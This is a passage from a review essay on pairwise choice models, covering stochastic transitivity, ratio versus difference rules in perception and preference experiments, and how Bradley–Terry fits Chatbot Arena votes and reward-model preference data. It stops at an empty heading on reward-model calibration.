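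If a person has some transitive order at every moment, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

because A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. The adviser's figures add up to exactly 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% satisfies weak transitivity but breaks this inequality, which requires at least 80% for the last pair. Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found violations about as often as chance would produce them. For Tversky's first participant, the largest sum for any three gambles is 1.15. With 20 choices per pair, its standard error is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be chance.

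This dispute matters more for whether people are rational than for whether one scale can fit their choices. The adviser is consistent each day, yet no fixed scores can reproduce her choices overall.

Cycles may be uncommon where nobody has designed the options to produce them. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the choices of all 28 participants fitted a single transitive order with noise, but the fit was poor when the researchers set tighter limits on how often people could choose against that order. A person can therefore have a stable ranking and still often choose against it. The broader debate continues. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people trade one attribute off against another with explanations in which they don't.

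### When different people want different things

Many violations appear only after researchers combine the choices of several people. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. This may be because KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare, but the same figures would arise if about half the people always preferred chocolate, the rest always preferred fruit, and most people in both groups liked KitKat more than M&M's.

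Among all 680 sets of three snacks, 41.8% violated strong transitivity, 10.7% moderate transitivity and 4.0% weak transitivity. Si showed that a mixture of people who each follow a one-scale model could explain all of these sets, as well as every set of four or five snacks. Flexibility alone doesn't account for this success, because for five options the mixture can fit only 4.8% of all possible patterns, compared with 11.7% for a model of a single person in which difficulty varies freely from pair to pair.

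A separate task gave more direct evidence that people's tastes differed. Each person said ten times whether they preferred Fruit Snacks or a 3 Musketeers bar, and ten times whether they preferred M&M's or the bar. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences.

Some of the violations are probably chance, because with 31 answers per pair, the standard error of a share near 50% is about nine percentage points. Si's result also doesn't show that difficulty plays no part. A population that is half Paris lovers and half Rome lovers could produce the holiday percentages, so pooled data like these can't show whether anyone found the choice hard. The lottery experiment is better evidence for difficulty because the researchers adjusted the lotteries to each student's taste.

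### Measuring difficulty and value

If difficulty affects choices, researchers will want to measure it separately from value. They often measure it by how random people's choices are or how confident people say they feel. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) compare both measures with how well a person understands a decision, which they define as the average payoff the person can expect from it. They prove that, in general, how two situations rank on any two of these measures doesn't determine how they rank on the third.

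Randomness and confidence concern whether a choice is right, while the payoff also depends on how much is lost with each mistake. Suppose A is better by 10 in half of all cases and B is better by 1 in the other half. Someone who errs only when A is better, in 8% of those cases, is wrong 4% of the time overall and loses 0.4 on average. Someone who errs only when B is better, in 20% of those cases, is wrong 10% of the time overall but loses just 0.1 on average.

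This problem partly disappears in experiments on weights or lights that pay participants only for correct answers. Chambers and colleagues show that confidence in these experiments ranks situations in the same way as understanding. For choices between things people value, they suggest asking how much someone would have to be paid to switch to the other option. The amount measures understanding if it can be expressed in units of utility.

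Stated amounts have their own noise, however. Economists have long found that people choose a safer lottery over a riskier one more often than their stated valuations of the two would suggest. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that noise alone can cause this discrepancy, from which many economists had concluded that people have no stable preferences or that one of the methods is biased. A person who prefers the safer lottery might choose it 90% of the time but give it the higher valuation only 60% of the time, because the valuations are noisier.

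When O'Donoghue and colleagues allowed for noise and for differences between people, 80–90% of several hundred experiments were compatible with stable preferences. But a more powerful test, which linked choices and valuations by the same people, rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. The test assumes that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, so it could also reject stability because that assumption is wrong. In either case, valuations are an uncertain check on a scale fitted to choices, because the two can differ in both directions.

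### Lapses

Like the bats that sometimes returned to the poorer feeder, human raters have lapses, for instance when they stop reading or press the wrong key. If a fraction L of answers are lapses and the rest follow a difference rule,

P(i over j) = L/2 + (1 − L) · F(r_i − r_j)

With a lapse rate of L = 0.02, the better option wins at most 99% of the time, however large its lead. Its win probability still rises with the gap between the scores, so lapses at a constant rate only change the shape of the link function. They don't cause violations of strong transitivity, but they distort fitted rewards if the model ignores them. A lapse rate that varies between pairs is a more serious problem. For example, if raters skim long answers, a good long answer may win less often against another long answer than its score predicts.

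In the simplest case, which economists call the tremble model, people always know which option is better but choose the other one with some fixed probability. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) includes this model as a special case of moderate utility.

Paying people more for correct answers might reduce lapses. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) models a person who can make more effort to tell similar stimuli apart more reliably. Higher pay makes the effort worthwhile, so the curve steepens and mistakes on easy comparisons become rarer. As the reward doubles from 20 to 40, 80 and 160 units, the fitted error rate at the easy end of the curve falls from 21% to 10%, 3% and 0.9%.

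These figures come from simulated choices. Zhang calculated the best strategy for each reward, generated 100 random answers at each of 19 stimulus levels, and fitted a standard curve that allows for lapses to the results. The simulation shows that deliberately saving effort can look like lapses in the fitted curve, but not how much real raters would improve if they were paid more.

### When one scale is good enough

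Defenders of one-scale models can accept that strong transitivity sometimes fails and still prefer a single scale, because the alternatives are hard to learn from limited data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity, the error in estimated choice probabilities can shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of options. Under moderate or weak transitivity alone, no method can guarantee an error below a fixed level. A model that allows for difficulty therefore needs further assumptions, such as a formula that links distance to the features of the options.

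How accurate the approximation must be depends on its use. Best-of-n sampling needs only the right order, which exists whenever weak transitivity holds. Si also analysed judgments of which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 answers per pair. Nearly 30% of the sets of three images violated strong transitivity, but only 0.9% violated weak transitivity. A single ranking could therefore agree with the majority judgments in almost every set of three.

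Training a KL-regularised policy also uses the sizes of the gaps, so it requires accurate probabilities. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of choices for each pair of trips gives poor ones:

| Pair | Actual choices | Fitted Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Paris plus $1 over Paris | 99% | 82% |
| Paris plus $1 over Rome | 51% | 68% |
| Paris over Rome | 50% | 33% |

The model is wrong by about 17 percentage points on every pair. The person likes Rome and Paris equally, but the model scores Rome well above Paris because Paris lost so often to a slightly better version of itself. A chatbot answer could be scored too low for the same reason if raters often compare it with a lightly edited copy.

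A model's average accuracy can hide this problem if near-copies are rare in the data. A better test is to hold out some comparisons, group them by how similar the two options are, and compare the predicted and actual shares in each group. With 400 independent answers in a group, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so an error of 17 points would be obvious. One scale is good enough for training if the remaining errors are too small to change which answers the policy favours, both for near-copies and for very different answers.

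## Does accuracy change when both options are worth more?

The most direct way to test between the two rules is to add the same amount to the value of both options. People should then choose the better option less often if they follow value ratios, but just as often as before if they follow value differences. The result applies only to the measure of value the researchers used.

### Two grey patches

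Brightness has physical units, so researchers can set the difference and the ratio exactly. Teodorescu, Moran and Usher (2015), in *Absolutely relative or relatively absolute*, showed people two flickering grey patches and asked them to pick the brighter one as quickly and accurately as possible. On a scale from 0 (the screen's darkest) to 1 (its brightest), the patches in ordinary trials had average brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.3. In the other trials, the researchers either added 0.2 to both, which preserved the difference, or multiplied both by 1.5, which preserved the ratio. Seven students made 1,200 choices each, with the three kinds of trial in random order.

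The table compares their accuracy with the predictions of two versions of Thurstone's model. One is a difference rule with constant noise, and the other is a ratio rule with noise proportional to brightness. In both, the amount of noise is set to match accuracy in ordinary trials.

| Pair | Observed accuracy | Difference rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 against 0.3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.6 against 0.5 (same difference) | 77% | 86% | 76% |
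| 0.6 against 0.45 (same ratio) | 86% | 95% | 86% |

The ratio rule's predictions are within about a percentage point of the observed accuracy each time. In a second experiment with seven students, every trial began with a tenth of a second at the ordinary brightness. The accuracies were 88%, 81% and 88%. The ratio rule predicts 77% for the middle figure, so accuracy fell less than predicted, but it was again equal for pairs with equal ratios.

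The flicker had the same spread in every condition, so if it had been the students' only difficulty, they would have done better with the wider gap of 0.15. They did not, so their own perception must have become less precise as the patches got brighter.

Neither rule explains how quickly participants answered. In the first experiment, correct answers took an average of 0.95 seconds in ordinary trials, 0.87 seconds for a brighter pair with the same difference, and 0.83 seconds for a brighter pair with the same ratio.

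### Speed, caution and noise

People who hurry make more mistakes, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from faster answers instead of the smaller ratio.

The drift diffusion model, a standard account of how people trade speed against accuracy, shows how the two are connected. A running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the value gap, while noise with variance s² per second pushes it up and down. The person chooses option i when the total reaches a threshold A, and option j when it reaches −A. A higher threshold means more caution. In the simplest version,

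P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp( −2A(v_i − v_j) / s² ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2A·v / s². The average time to decide is

T = A / (v_i − v_j) · tanh( A(v_i − v_j) / s² )

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a threshold, a noise variance and a gap of 1, the better option wins 88% of the time. Higher overall value could speed up the decision in at least three ways:

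| Change | Better option wins | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.76 |
| Noise variance doubles | 73% | 0.46 |
| Threshold halves | 73% | 0.23 |
| Evidence about the gap builds up twice as fast | 98% | 0.48 |

Response times alone can't distinguish these three cases, but accuracy helps because it falls in the first two and rises in the third.

Growing noise can also turn this model into a ratio rule. If s² is k times the overall value, the log-odds of choosing i are

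(2A / k) · (v_i − v_j) / (v_i + v_j)

which depends only on the ratio of the values. Doubling both values then leaves accuracy unchanged and halves the decision time, even though the person tracks a difference throughout.

Teodorescu and colleagues fitted several models to their first experiment. A diffusion model in which noise grew with brightness matched both accuracy and speed, and it worked better when the standard deviation of the noise, rather than its variance, was proportional to perceived brightness. A model with a compressed brightness scale and constant noise failed because it wrongly predicted slower answers for 0.6 against 0.5 than for 0.4 against 0.3. A model that divided each brightness by the total matched accuracy but not speed. Neither a compressed scale nor simple normalisation therefore fully explains the ratio rule for brightness.

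### Forty datasets

Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, looked for the same effect in 40 datasets of choices between two options. They included only datasets in which people chose at their own pace and the pairs of options had at least two levels of overall value. The raw data for every trial also had to be available, which ruled out most older studies. The researchers excluded animal experiments and complicated designs, such as those in which people divide resources between themselves and others.

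The researchers started from the small literature on overall value, asked two academic mailing lists for data and searched online, stopping when they had 40 datasets. The online search supplied 12, from studies that had not focused on overall value, so the people who ran them had little reason to favour a particular result. Datasets cited in the overall-value literature did not differ significantly from the others.

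For each dataset, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the log-odds of a correct choice from the pair's overall value and the size of its value gap. Both were measured in standard deviations within the dataset, and their coefficients could vary from person to person. A similar regression predicted the logarithm of the response time. The researchers then averaged the coefficients for overall value across datasets, giving more precise estimates more influence.

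| What people chose between | Datasets | Effect on log-odds of a correct choice | p-value | Effect on log response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7 | −0.255 | below 0.001 | −0.024 |
| Preferred items, such as snacks | 21 | 0.029 | 0.289 | −0.046 |
| Numbers and gambles | 7 | −0.019 | 0.67 | −0.006 |
| Symbols with learned values | 5 | 0.014 | 0.805 | −0.047 |
| All | 40 | −0.038 | 0.146 | −0.035 |

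For brightness, a rise of one standard deviation in overall value would lower accuracy from 86% to about 83%. For preferences, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the same rise runs from about −0.02 to 0.08 in log-odds, so someone who was right 80% of the time would on average end up between 79.6% and 81.3%.

A choice between snacks is "correct" if the person picks the one they rated higher beforehand. If choices followed the ratio of these ratings, accuracy would change much more than it does on average. Under a Bradley–Terry model in which the log-odds are proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, someone who picks a snack rated 2.5 over one rated 1.5 in 80% of comparisons would pick one rated 8.5 over one rated 7.5 in only 58%. The average result for preferences is therefore strong evidence against a ratio rule on ratings.

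The datasets disagree with one another, which weakens the evidence that a difference rule on ratings holds everywhere. Pirrone and colleagues estimated that the true effect of overall value on accuracy varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.154. If these effects are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between −0.34 and 0.26. Among the 21 preference datasets, accuracy rose significantly with overall value in five and fell significantly in two. The two clearest cases had coefficients of 0.210 and −0.283. Accuracy generally fell in the brightness datasets, but not in the one with the most participants (61).

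Some of this spread may come from the studies' designs. Several were not designed to test overall value and did not keep difficulty constant across its levels. Measuring overall value in standard deviations may also contribute, because one standard deviation is a smaller change in value in a study with a narrow range of values, so a ratio rule predicts a smaller effect there.

### Why people choose faster

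Response times changed more consistently with overall value than accuracy did. People answered about 3% faster for each standard deviation increase in overall value, except when they chose between numbers or gambles.

People may choose faster between two good options partly because the difference is easier to notice, but that can't be the whole explanation because they also speed up when there is no difference. In *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, Pirrone, Wen and Li (2018) asked 21 people to choose between two arrays of dots, some of which contained equal numbers. They focused on the equal pairs because two equal arrays have a gap of zero on any scale, physical or perceived. People answered faster when the equal arrays held more dots, by about 0.003 seconds per dot. Their overall reward had no detectable effect. With no gap, the average decision time in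 the diffusion model is A² / s², so the faster answers require a lower threshold (A) or more noise (s).

Another explanation is that looking at an option multiplies its value, so attention has more effect when both options are good. If so, people should favour the option they looked at last more strongly as overall value rises, but *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reports that this bias does not increase.

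It may also be sensible to decide faster when both options are worth more. Suppose each second of delay reduces the worth of whatever a person chooses by 1%. Each second then takes away about 0.05 if both options are worth about 5, and about 1 if both are worth about 100, while the benefit of picking the better one depends only on the gap between them. Steverson, Chung and colleagues (2019) proved in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure* that when the loss is proportional in this way, the best strategy is to decide sooner as both options improve. If each second takes away a fixed amount instead, the best time to decide doesn't depend on overall value. A person who follows the proportional-loss strategy will gather less evidence about good options, and so may choose less accurately even if they compare options only by the difference in value.

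### When people do better with better options

Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) reported in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* that people can be faster and more accurate when both options are worth more. In their first study, 44 people rated snacks and then chose between snacks from the same third of the rating scale. Another 50 people did the same with abstract images. Both groups chose faster when the overall value of the options was higher. When the analysis controlled for the gap in ratings, accuracy rose with overall value for the images (p = 0.001) but not reliably for the snacks (p = 0.376).

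A third study used points instead of ratings. Its 70 participants learned that 12 colours along a rainbow stood for 1 to 12 points, and then chose between groups of six coloured squares. The researchers made a high-value version of each pair by adding 4 points to every square, and a low-value version by subtracting 4. In one example, the groups are worth 18 and 9 points in the low version, and 66 and 57 in the high version, so the difference stays at 9 but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.16. If noise were proportional to value, with c = 0.25, accuracy on this pair would fall from 96% to 66%. Instead, people became more accurate as overall value rose (p = 0.004).

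Moving the zero of the points scale would not make the ratio rule fit. If people treat every group as worth 100 points more than it is, the predicted fall in accuracy is smaller, but it never becomes a rise. A difference rule on points also fails, because it predicts no change. A difference rule could still fit if points are the wrong value scale and felt value grows faster at the upper end. If felt value is the square of the points, for example, the gap between 66 and 57 is larger than the gap between 18 and 9.

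Memory might also affect the result. Bays and Dowding found in *Fidelity of the representation of value in decision-making* that people remember very low and very high learned rewards more precisely than intermediate ones. This could explain why participants were more accurate with high-value groups than with intermediate ones, but it also predicts that they would be more accurate with low-value groups. They were instead less accurate with low-value groups than with intermediate ones (p = 0.026).

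Pirrone and Tsetsos (2022), in *On multiple sources of value sensitivity*, argued that the brain may still compress high values despite the higher accuracy, with greater motivation making up for the compression at the decision stage. They also suspected that the experimental design had affected motivation. In half of the blocks, a message told participants whether the coming choices would all have low, middling or high values, which could have made them more aware of overall value.

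In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) reported a follow-up experiment with 52 people, using the coloured squares but only blocks that mixed all three levels. People were again more accurate (p = 0.027) and faster (p < 0.001) at higher values. This answers the objection about the blocks but doesn't rule out greater motivation, since people can still see that a pair is valuable when it appears. Shevlin and colleagues replied that a correct choice gained the same number of points at every level, so greater motivation would itself need explaining.

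They also pointed out that compressed values combined with extra motivation would produce the same behaviour as increased sensitivity to value. That is right for predicting choices in the same task, but the distinction matters when the task changes, because an advantage that depends on motivation could disappear if raters are tired or have nothing to gain.

The messages also provided evidence that people don't deliberately take less care when both options are good. Knowing that a block contained high-value options slowed people down relative to middling blocks in all three original studies, although the effect was clearly significant only for the images.

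The increase in accuracy doesn't extend to every kind of value. Shevlin and colleagues found no such effect in a separate task with complicated lotteries, and suggested that people may process numerical outcomes differently. In the 40-dataset reanalysis, the one dataset from their work that used numbers shows a significant fall in accuracy as both options' values rise (coefficient −0.130).

### How one model gives both results

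A model called the leaky competing accumulator can produce falling accuracy under some settings and rising accuracy under others. It keeps a separate total for each option and updates the totals step by step:

new X_i = max( 0, k·X_i + I_i − β·X_j + noise )

The input I_i depends on the option's value. A fraction k of the old total remains after each step. The other option's total, X_j, reduces this option's total with strength β. The person chooses whichever option's total reaches a threshold first.

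Both totals are small at first, so they hardly inhibit each other, and strong inputs raise both quickly. As the totals grow, they inhibit each other more, and the difference between the inputs matters more. If the threshold is fixed, two strong inputs can trigger a decision before their difference has had much effect, which makes choices faster but less accurate. Teodorescu and colleagues found that this model fitted their brightness data without any noise that grows with brightness.

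Pirrone and colleagues simulated the model, keeping the gap between the inputs at 2 while increasing their sum. Accuracy generally fell, as it had for brightness. But when they combined leakage and inhibition with a threshold that dropped during each decision, at the same rate whatever the inputs, accuracy rose while response times still fell. This is probably because strong inputs can carry the better option's total over the threshold while it is still high. Weak inputs keep both totals low, so no decision is made until the threshold has dropped far enough for random noise to reach it.

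Pirrone and colleagues call these simulations preliminary. The simulations show that one mechanism could produce both patterns, but not that it did so in the 40 datasets. Because the model can produce either result, researchers can't use a change in accuracy to test it unless they also have separate evidence about the threshold, such as how accuracy changes when they impose a deadline.

### What ratings can hide

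Even if people are equally accurate at low and high ratings, they could still be following a ratio rule on some underlying value, because the ratings may already be close to its logarithm. Suppose snacks worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 receive ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Someone who follows a ratio rule on worth will be as accurate with snacks rated 2 and 4 as with snacks rated 8 and 10, because one snack is worth twice the other in both pairs.

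A ratio rule on worth can fit the preference data only if ratings are close to the logarithm of worth. If ratings were the square root of worth, a ratio rule on worth would also be a ratio rule on ratings, and accuracy would still fall as both ratings rose by the same amount. The data therefore leave two main possibilities, which only a second measure of value could distinguish: choices approximately follow differences on a scale close to the ratings, or they follow ratios on a scale close to the exponential of the ratings.

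Ratings also contain errors, which may be larger on some parts of the scale than on others. If people rate their favourite snacks more consistently than middling ones, their choices will agree with their ratings more often at the top of the scale, even if the choice rule is the same at every level. Apparent accuracy would also change if people gave many excellent snacks the highest rating, because a small gap in ratings could then represent a large gap in value.

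Numbers are less open to this problem because their scale doesn't come from people's ratings. In the three number datasets that Pirrone and colleagues classed as perceptual, the coefficients for accuracy were −0.024, −0.012 and 0.036, and their Bayesian analyses favoured no effect in each case. These results support a difference rule, but they may not apply to brightness or taste, because people know how to subtract numbers.

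Steverson and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to test preferences without ratings. Their 80 participants chose between lotteries that could pay $20, $5 or a snack. Moving the same amount of probability from the $5 prize to the $20 prize in both lotteries adds the same expected utility to each, however much the person values the three outcomes. In the experiment, adding $3 to the average payout of both lotteries sped up choices as much as widening the gap between them by $1.08.

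The same method could test the choice rule. If someone chooses lottery A over lottery B 75% of the time, a difference rule on expected utility predicts the same percentage after both lotteries improve by the same amount, while a ratio rule predicts that it will move towards 50%. The researcher would not need to know the person's utilities, but would have to assume that expected utility holds. The researcher would also have to control how long people take to decide, since haste could push choices towards 50% too.

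## What raters of AI outputs reveal about the link

In the experiments on grey patches and snacks, researchers controlled the pairs and collected many choices from each person. The comparisons used to train AI systems contain much less information. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the available datasets typically record a prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one, and often lack reliable rater identifiers. Most pairs have only one label. Researchers therefore almost never observe the probability that a particular rater prefers one answer to another, which is what a link function predicts.

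To estimate probabilities, researchers have to group comparisons. They can add up all the votes between two chatbots, across prompts and voters, or check a reward model's predictions across thousands of different pairs. Either kind of data can test whether a single score per option, combined with the logistic curve, fits the choices, but neither can show whether raters follow differences or ratios, because neither includes an independent measure of value.

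### Transitivity in Chatbot Arena

Much of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each chatbot a single Bradley–Terry score.

A leaderboard makes little sense if majorities prefer chatbot A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports such a cycle, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity, in the observed votes on three early chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. One example is weak evidence, because among many sets of three chatbots, some can form a cycle by chance. In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), the Bradley–Terry ranking kept the order A, B, C in 77.29% of all sets in which A won most of its votes against B, and B against C. The other 22.71% do not necessarily violate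 transitivity, since a narrow majority between two similar chatbots can disagree with the ranking by chance.

Most statistical tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset can pass because it contains too little evidence. The test in Toyoda's *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails, and rejects this only if the votes contradict it in every set of three options. If the better option won 55% of the comparisons in every pair, confirming transitivity at the 5% level would take 423 comparisons per pair. Toyoda applied the test only to simulated choices among 3 to 15 options. It also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which Chatbot Arena doesn't provide.

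### How well Bradley–Terry fits the votes

The Bradley–Terry model also requires choices to obey Luce's product rule, which means that the log-odds around any loop of chatbots must sum to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested this on a release of 57,477 Arena votes. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured by their squares, unexplained. When Xing simulated votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, the unexplained share averaged 2.5% by chance alone and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

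Xing interprets the excess as a pattern that no single reward can represent, but it shows only that no single reward can represent it with a logistic link. Suppose that choices follow the Thurstone model, with A half a noise standard deviation above B, and B the same distance above C. The log-odds are then 0.807 for each of the two smaller gaps and 1.668 for the larger one. The smaller two add up to 1.614 rather than 1.668, even though one score per option fits the choices perfectly with a normal curve. This mismatch accounts for only about 0.02% of the squared log-odds in the example. The excess in Chatbot Arena votes is 1.7 percentage points over chance, so switching to a normal curve would probably not explain it.

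Xing's explanation is that some differences between answers are harder to notice than others, so voters' accuracy depends on the pair as well as the size of the gap. Xing acknowledges that combining different voters and prompts could produce the same misfit. The misfit is small either way. The best Bradley–Terry scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and Xing attributes about 0.0013 of that to a real failure of the model.

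*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) tested both standard models on sets of 5 to 21 chatbots from the same leaderboard. The Thurstone model fitted the top nine well, but the misfit grew with the number of chatbots and was significant at 21. Larger sets contain more pairs and votes, which also makes a given misfit easier to detect.

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the fit by allowing the noise in two chatbots' scores to be correlated, as in Thurstone's full equation. They used 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 chatbots. Their most flexible model without ties had 645 parameters instead of 129, but reduced the average loss only from 0.6351 to 0.6342. Bradley–Terry can therefore have errors that a large dataset reveals and still fit almost as well on average as a much more flexible model.

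*DashArena* (2026) compared eight models that generate data dashboards and found that replacing the logistic curve with the normal one left the ranking unchanged. An AI judge supplied the 3,325 preferences, so they provide little evidence about people. Even with human raters, an unchanged ranking would not be evidence for either curve, because the two give such similar probabilities.

### Votes between related chatbots

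In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) predicted that a single scale would fit votes between closely related chatbots poorly, because voters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against other chatbots implied 60.3%.

The researchers first analyzed 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024. For each kind of relationship between chatbots, they estimated a number k that multiplies the Bradley–Terry log-odds, setting k to 1 for unrelated chatbots. They then repeated the analysis using 135,634 votes on newer chatbots.

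| Relationship | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The 2025 estimates are individually less certain, but together they differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004).

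Bradley–Terry fits the votes much better for unrelated chatbots. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from each pair's direct votes with those implied by the two chatbots' results against shared opponents. Bradley–Terry predicts a slope of 1 between the two. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated chatbots and 1.28 for versions of the same model. Tversky and Russo found the same pattern with rectangles, and changing the link function would not remove it.

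The size of the effect depends partly on how researchers treat ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated chatbots. When the analysis included ties as a separate outcome, the estimate for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21. The effect may arise because individual voters find near-copies easier to compare, or because voters differ in how much they like features that related chatbots share.

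Even if the single scale does fail, the leaderboard is hardly affected, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated chatbots. Correcting for relatedness moved chatbots by an average of 2.2 points on the leaderboard's scale, and none by more than 8. The failure could matter more for reward models, since developers often ask raters to compare two answers from the same language model. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a k of 1.17 for summaries from the same model (interval 1.08 to 1.24). The effect was not clear in the training portion alone, so they consider the question open.

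### How pooling changes the curve

Even if every rater follows a logistic curve exactly, their combined choices generally do not. Suppose two raters agree on every answer's score but differ in how consistently they choose. Rater A's log-odds are twice the score gap, Rater B's are half the gap, and each rater supplies half of the labels.

| Score gap | Rater A | Rater B | Pooled | Logistic curve matched at a gap of 1 |
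|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 98.8% |

The pooled log-odds are 1.11 at a gap of 1, 1.79 at a gap of 2 and 2.76 at a gap of 4. With a logistic link, they would double each time the gap doubled. Rater A almost never makes mistakes at large gaps, so nearly all the mistakes there come from Rater B, and the pooled curve approaches 100% more slowly than a logistic curve would. A single score per answer still works here, but the logistic link is wrong.

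If the raters disagree about the scores themselves, pooling can rule out a single scale altogether. Suppose that one rater gives a terse answer a score of 4 and a long answer 0, while the other gives them 0 and 4. Both give an improved version of the terse answer one point more than the original. With ordinary logistic choices, the pooled results are:

- The original terse answer beats the long one 50% of the time.
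- The improved terse answer beats the original 73% of the time.
- The improved terse answer beats the long one 52% of the time.

This is the Paris and Rome pattern again, although neither rater finds any pair unusually hard to compare.

Pooling two logistic raters with equal weight can't produce a cycle of majority preferences, because the majority always favours the answer with the higher total score across both raters. Pooling three raters can produce a cycle if, for example, one clearly ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each about two times in three.

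Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that whether such a circle arises for a reward model depends on which answers the model can distinguish. If it can't distinguish X from Z, it must give them equal rewards and predict 50% for a comparison that Z wins two times in three. If it can distinguish all three answers, no rewards fit the circle. The authors prove that a reward model's avoidable loss is the sum of two parts, one from failing to distinguish answers and the other from forcing inconsistent pooled choices onto one scale. More detailed representations reduce the first part but can increase the second. In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total loss.

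Besides raters who lapse, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe careless raters who follow a logistic curve that is less steep throughout. A rater who answers half the comparisons at random chooses the better answer 69% of the time at a score gap of 2, and so does a rater whose log-odds are 0.4 times the gap. At a gap of 6, the first chooses the better answer 75% of the time and the second 92%. Easy comparisons are therefore the best way to tell the two apart, and Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend monitoring raters with questions whose answers are highly certain.

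Even one person's choices may combine several curves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress or distressing material could change a rater's preferences during a work session. The recorded probability would then be an average over the rater's states, which has the same mathematical consequences as averaging over people. They propose tests but report no experiments.

### Ratings alongside choices

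The ratings in PRISM can't serve as a separate measure of value, because they determine the choice. People rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the conversation continued with the answer they rated highest. Plotting how often an answer was chosen against the gap in ratings would therefore give a step from 0 to 100% at a gap of zero, whatever the link between value and choice.

The ratings show that people use the scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on PRISM and converted its rewards into predicted ratings for 1,394 people. Giving each person their own slope and offset, both adjusted towards the average to limit the effect of small samples, reduced the typical prediction error from 25.52 to 23.33 points (8.58%).

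Raj's results are only limited evidence that raters' choice curves differ in steepness. Raj found that much of the improvement came from the offsets, which raise all of a person's ratings equally and cancel out when that person compares two answers. A smaller part came from the slopes, and a steep slope might mean that someone likes to use the ends of the scale, not that they choose more consistently. On held-out pairs, the individual corrections lowered the average Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7%, but the change for the median pair was close to zero. A minority of people accounted for most of the gain.

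HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closer to what a test requires. It includes a rating for each answer and a separate judgment of which answer is better and by how much, from slightly to much better. Researchers can plot the share of raters who prefer an answer against the difference in ratings, but the result would average over people and prompts. How the ratings relate to value is unknown, as it is for ratings of snacks. "Much better" is also a response on a scale, so interpreting it requires a judgment function like those in Birnbaum's theory.

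### Calibration of reward models

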